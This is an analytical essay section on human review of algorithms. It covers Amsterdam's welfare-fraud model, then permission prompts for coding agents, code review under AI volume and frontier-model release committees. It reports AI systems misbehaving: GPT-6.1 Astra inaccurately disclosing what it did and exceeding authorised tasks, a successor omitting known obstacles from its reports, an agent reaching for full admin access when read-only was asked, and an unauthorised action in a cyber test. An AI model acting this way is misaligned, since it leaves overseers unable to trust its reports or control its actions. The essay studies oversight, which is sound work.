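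Amsterdam ended the project after the live pilot, in which a model that had passed the earlier reviews went wrong on new applicants. Green treats monitoring a system in use mainly as a supplement to the tests an agency does beforehand. Amsterdam's experience suggests that approval should come in steps, first for a small pilot and then for general use only if the pilot succeeds.

The missing experiment would have mattered if the project had continued, because the city had not shown how often the employees who checked each flag would reject a wrong one. Rejecting it could have spared an honest applicant an investigation. The city relied on instructions and training, which have a mixed record in experiments. Even a good checker, seeing one file at a time, would have struggled to notice that the model wrongly flagged too many women.

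Elected politicians influenced the outcome, although nobody had asked them to vote before the pilot. Groot Wassink had to defend the results to them, and he evidently didn't think he could. That supports Green's argument that an agency's leaders should be accountable rather than its reviewers.

### The caseworkers' bias

After Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers select applications, although its own analysis had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare system.

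This is a weakness in how Amsterdam applied prior review, and Green's proposal encourages it by putting the burden of proof on the new system. If officials must be certain that an algorithm won't discriminate, they will never approve one. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that people can only really establish it after it has occurred. Caseworkers couldn't meet a standard of certainty either. A fairer rule would put algorithms and caseworkers through the same tests and compare the results.

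Green answers part of this in a footnote, noting that an agency that rejects an algorithm doesn't have to keep its existing practice. Amsterdam could have trained its caseworkers or selected some applications at random. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

### Cost, delay and who does the judging

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It probably spent most of this on building the model rather than reviewing it. Delay could have cost more, since the city would have forgone €2.4 million for each year it waited if its projection had been right.

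Let *p* be the chance that a proposed system is a bad one, *s* the chance that review stops it if it is, *L* the loss from using it, *K* the cost of the review and *B* the benefit lost while a good system waits. If review never stops a good system, it is worth having when

*p·s·L > K + (1 − p)·B*

This example assumes that *K* is €0.5 million, *B* is €2.4 million and the system has an even chance of being bad. A review that stops 80% of bad systems then pays for itself if using a bad one would cost more than about €4.3 million. If the review stops only 10% of them, that cost would have to exceed €34 million. A review that almost always ends in approval is therefore hard to justify except for the most dangerous systems.

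One reason to expect a low *s* is that the agency assesses its own tool. Before the pilot had tested the claim, Amsterdam stated in its public register that the model could select applications "better than a staff member", and the statement was still there in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended. According to TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell how far statistical tests match the legal test for discrimination. An agency can therefore pass the tests it chose and still break the law.

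Outsiders can check an agency's work if the agency cooperates. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Amsterdam was still unusually open. When Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, requested impact assessments from the country's ten largest cities, all but two missed the legal deadline for a decision.

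### Do these reviews ever stop a system?

Canada has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for many federal systems since 2020. The questionnaire assigns each system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and systems at the top level need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, but no score forbids a system outright. Departments have to publish the results before they launch a system, so the published record leaves out most projects they dropped. Finding out whether the assessments discourage bad ideas would require a list of every assessment departments began, including those for systems they never launched.

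American surveillance ordinances let elected councils veto a system, but councils can also approve one that their advisers opposed. In 2023 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board recommended rejecting a police plan for about 500 streetlight cameras with number-plate readers, and the city council approved it anyway. Green's examples of American cities curbing algorithms are bans on facial recognition and predictive policing, which local campaigners won despite resistance from agencies. These cases suggest that it matters who opposes a system and whether they have the power to block it, though they don't show how often a routine review stops one.

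Approving a system in advance can also lend it legitimacy, as human review of its decisions can. An agency whose system has passed a human rights assessment, a consultant's audit and a council vote has a better defence than one that can only point to a caseworker. If the reviews were weak, that defence is undeserved. De Zwart said that Amsterdam had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea".

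A democratic vote doesn't fully solve this, because Amsterdam's welfare recipients, about 35,000 at the end of 2024, are a small minority of its residents, and a majority may be happy to have them investigated. The Participation Council represented the people who would bear the harm, but it could only advise. Giving such a body a veto would protect them better, but the body could also block a system that would spare many of them an investigation. A middle course would be to let it delay a system until the agency had answered its objections in public and the elected council had voted.

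### Distrusting the reviewers

Johann Laux, who later defended Article 14 with Baum, proposed a way to keep case-level reviewers without relying on their good judgment. In his 2023 article *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, he observed that democracies guard against incompetent or dishonest officials by holding regular elections, dividing power and letting courts review decisions. Laux would treat people who oversee AI with the same suspicion, requiring them to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently.

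Amsterdam could have tested its reviewers and its model together. The employee who checked a flag could have recorded which fact in the file justified an investigation. A colleague could have reassessed a random sample of applications, including some the model had passed, without knowing which ones the model had flagged. The city could then have published how often staff rejected flags and how often investigations found nothing, broken down by gender and nationality.

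Laux's principles come from democratic theory, and agencies would still have to test whether they improve decisions about welfare or bail. Two people who share a decision may each assume the other has read the file. Extra checks also take staff time.

A limited term would be useful for the algorithms too. A council could approve a system for one year and require new results before renewing it, because applicants, laws and staff habits change, as the habits of Kentucky's bail judges did. Smart Check's bias changed direction between two sets of applications, so an approval based only on the earlier set would have been out of date before the pilot ended.

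## Human sign-off on AI agents and frontier model releases

Amsterdam planned to have officials approve the model and employees then check each application it flagged. Companies that build and use the newest AI systems have a similar arrangement. Executives and committees approve the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Users then approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of steps, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. Both are forms of sign-off, in which a named person or committee must agree before an action or a release goes ahead.

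### Approving an agent one action at a time

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before many kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

As in Poland and Spain, this rate alone can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. Most commands are routine, and if 1 in 2,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.95%.

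Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors, paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The operators Bainbridge described lost attention in a similar way.

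Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier is the basis of "auto mode", which lets only actions that seem safe go ahead without a request for approval. Anthropic started making auto mode the default in August 2026.

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

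There are reasons to be cautious about this study. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents work for longer. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her employer's database. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused. At one customer, the classifier refused at least one command in about 10% of sessions, and some of those refusals may have been mistakes.

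Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users had already stopped reviewing every action. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off.

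As users gain experience, they seem to switch from approving an agent's actions to supervising it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. This resembles the role Baum and Laux prefer, in which a person stands outside a process and can step in. The study does not show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

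People are more demanding about plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. They may reject a plan simply because they dislike it, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. But users judging a plan know what they want, which the agent may not, whereas they may know less than the agent does about the 60th command of the afternoon.

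### What a weak reviewer is worth

Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 requests a year and 1 in 2,000 is harmful, which makes 25 harmful requests. Reviewers who catch 70% of them let 7 or 8 through. The testers in Anthropic's study did much worse than that:

| Who checks the requests | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests let through each year |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewers (invented figure) | 70% | 7.5 |
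| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | 21.6 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 23.8 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 2.8 |
| The classifier and the testers together | 89.6% | 2.6 |

The cost of a mistake determines whether such review is worth having. In the notation used earlier, review pays when

*e·d·H > (1−e)·f·C + the cost of reviewing*

Suppose each review takes 15 seconds, the reviewer's time costs £60 an hour, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, which wastes £5 each time. Review then costs about £15,000 a year. A tired reviewer who catches only 5% of harmful requests stops an average of 1.25 a year, so the review pays for itself if a harmful action does more than £12,000 of damage. If each does £1 million of damage, the same reviewer prevents an average of £1.25 million of damage a year.

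The same reviewer also lets through almost £24 million of harm. Even a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful actions lets through £7.5 million. Reviewers would have to catch 99.6% of harmful actions to let through only one in ten years. Even weak review is worth paying for when a single mistake is extremely costly, but it can't be the main safeguard.

The company can do more by reducing the number of harmful requests. If it limits what its agents can access, so that they make 2.5 harmful requests a year instead of 25, the reviewer who catches 70% of them will let through fewer than one a year. To get the same result with 25 requests, the reviewer would have to catch 97%.

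The formula also helps to decide where to add human review to an automated check. On the figures from Anthropic's study, having people review all 50,000 requests as well would stop one additional harmful action about every seven years. At £15,000 a year, that review is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs more than about £105,000. Consistent with this result, Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reviewing only those requests would also give people fewer to read, which should help them stay alert. But a shorter list is not enough, because the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

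### Reviewing code when output doubles

Software developers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can read and comment on before it becomes part of the product. This review is more thorough than approving a command, but AI has made it harder to sustain.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

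The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. For every 100 pull requests the company had handled before, the figures imply roughly the following:

| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
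| Approved or looked without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | **100** | **310** |

The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, even though the company's reviewers did more commented reviews in total than before. About nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. Automated reviewers made up for much of the decline, as their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

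The decline affected all pull requests and came from their sheer number, not from people approving AI's work without scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human comments had been preventing many serious faults, reversals should have risen when the share of changes receiving those comments halved, unless the automated reviewers caught the same faults. The researchers point out that reversals miss many defects, as well as code that works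 today but will be hard to maintain, and they could not rule out a slow decline in quality.

Code review also teaches colleagues how the software works. Someone who has read a change is better prepared to repair it when it fails at night. Automated review does not give anyone this preparation. A team can lose this benefit long before the number of reversals changes.

The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and set an ambitious target, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than most. A similar but less clear pattern appears in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive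 contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests that another person had formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Using AI to help review code does not seem to solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no evidence that those who used AI for reviews had less trouble keeping up. A survey can't establish cause, however, and interviews suggested that some developers turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

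### Who approves a frontier model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published more about its release decisions than most agencies publish about theirs. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior OpenAI staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group cannot stop a release on its own. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections.

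On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the announcement came a day before the company's developer conference and was a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

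This is good evidence that internal sign-off can stop a release even when the timing is awkward for the company. However, the refusal did the company fairly little harm. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. A committee that can cause a delay of this length might still be unable to cancel a product that has no replacement.

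Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI held the two models to the same standard. Jain had criticised how GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work to users. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the next release, quotes OpenAI's safety document as saying that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been better than the shelved model on this point, and good enough overall, but checking that would require the shelved model's scores and the pass mark. The Free Press Journal notes that the report of the cancellation did not even say which two safety tests had gone badly.

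Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing evidence, but they do not always agree. Those who tested GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed about how much its potentially dangerous abilities had grown. When results conflict, someone at the company has to decide which to believe, and that person may also be responsible for releasing the model.

Two agreements are meant to make such decisions more dependable. One is an accord that six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by ignoring its auditor.

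The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who is responsible for what. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part on responsibility, under which a company must divide up four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must describe the division in its safety framework and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a healthy attitude to risk.

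OpenAI's structure fits these categories fairly well. Its leadership would own the risk, the Safety Advisory Group would support and monitor, and the board committee would oversee. Assurance means checking that the rest of the arrangement works, so it should come from someone who did not help make the decision.

| | Who decides on a release | Who can object, and with what force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own process | The company's leadership | An advisory group can recommend against it, and a board committee oversees |
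| White House accord | The company | An external auditor, without legal force |
| EU code of practice | The company, which must say who is responsible for what | The European Commission, if the company breaks the AI Act |

In all three cases the company decides when to release its model. Green's institutional oversight would give that decision to the public or an elected body. The EU's approach comes closest because a public authority can at least penalise a bad decision. None of the three gives the people a model could harm a say before its release, whereas even Amsterdam's benefit recipients had an advisory council.

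### What carries over from public agencies

High volume weakens review in software companies much as it did in Polish job centres. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests, like a clerk with too many job seekers, must spend less time on each case or leave some unchecked. The company that He and colleagues studied did both.

Time pressure also affects release committees. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness there, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Leaders can ease the pressure when they want to. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development and that its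 new requirements slow down releases. The review may go to the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI does not promise that it always will.

Responsibility is easy to spread around in both settings. If a released model causes harm, the advisory group can say it only made recommendations, the executives can say they listened to experts, and the evaluators can say they only ran tests. The EU's four categories should make this harder. With agents, permission requests can shift the blame to a user who approved a harmful command after dozens of harmless ones. That user could well be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. An automatic check returns some of the responsibility to the company that built it.

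A public agency that has bought an algorithm wants people to believe that its reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic, by contrast, had a commercial reason to show that reviewers miss mistakes, because it wanted customers to accept an automatic replacement for them. Both claims therefore need independent testing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Replacing a human reviewer with a more accurate automatic check is easier to justify for an agent's commands than for benefit claims. A person reviews a benefit claim partly to protect the claimant's dignity and provide individual justice, and those reasons don't apply to a command such as renaming a file. Many software mistakes can also be reversed, unlike a week in jail, and developers can often test a change on a copy first.

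Other differences make human sign-off less reliable. The first is that serious errors can be much rarer and much more damaging. Officials who screen fraud alerts regularly see wrong outputs, which at least gives them practice. Suppose a company releases ten models a year and one release in 50 would be disastrous. A committee that approved everything would be right 98% of the time, and on average five years would pass before anyone discovered the flaw in its method. Its members could not learn from experience, and a good record would be almost no evidence of good judgment.

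An agent can also argue for its own request. The screeners in Allegheny County saw a number from 1 to 20, but an agent can explain why a command is necessary and answer the user's questions. This can help when the explanation is quick to check, as when the agent says a command will delete only temporary files and the screen lists the files it would delete. If the agent offers only a confident summary, the user may become more willing to approve without judging any better, as happened with explanations in several of the experiments on algorithmic advice.

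The problem is worse if the agent's account is incomplete. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its actions accurately, and a supervisor who relied only on such a model's reports could not correct actions they omitted. The second check in Detroit similarly failed because it relied on the same video as the first.

The approver may also understand the work less well than the system does. This is Bainbridge's "impossible task" again, and it will become more common as models improve. Review can still work in some of these cases, because people can know what they asked for without knowing how to do it. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier stopped Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Many people would miss the mismatch if they saw only the command, but a person with no knowledge of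 cloud software could have spotted it if the approval request had shown "read-only billing access" beside "full control of the account".

### When vigilance has helped

In a cyber test, a human reviewer stopped the most serious unauthorised action by an AI agent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report, as described in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026). The report also found that several outcomes had depended on human vigilance rather than on a dependable technical barrier.

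Cases like this are a sound argument against removing people wherever an automatic check exists. But one reported catch doesn't show how often human vigilance works. In the arithmetic above, even reviewers who catch only 5% of harmful requests would have a success to report most years. The institute also did not expect vigilance to be enough against more capable agents.

Neely argues that approvers need information that doesn't come from the agent. The bail judges and child welfare screeners who improved on a score had information that didn't come from the score. For an agent, this could be a log it cannot edit, a list of the files a command would change, or the results of tests somebody else wrote. In UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, the lawyer Everett Lupton says that nobody can follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions in a short time,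 so companies also need limits on access, detailed logs and automatic shutdown when something unusual happens.

Companies could test release committees as well as users. An evaluator could prepare safety files for ten past or invented models, omit an important failed test from each or bury it in an appendix, and count how often the committee noticed the problem. The evaluator should also include some files without such flaws, to see whether the committee objects to everything. Ten flawed files are too few to measure precisely how often the committee catches problems, but enough to show if it misses nearly all of them. The company would learn this before relying on the committee to stop a dangerous release.
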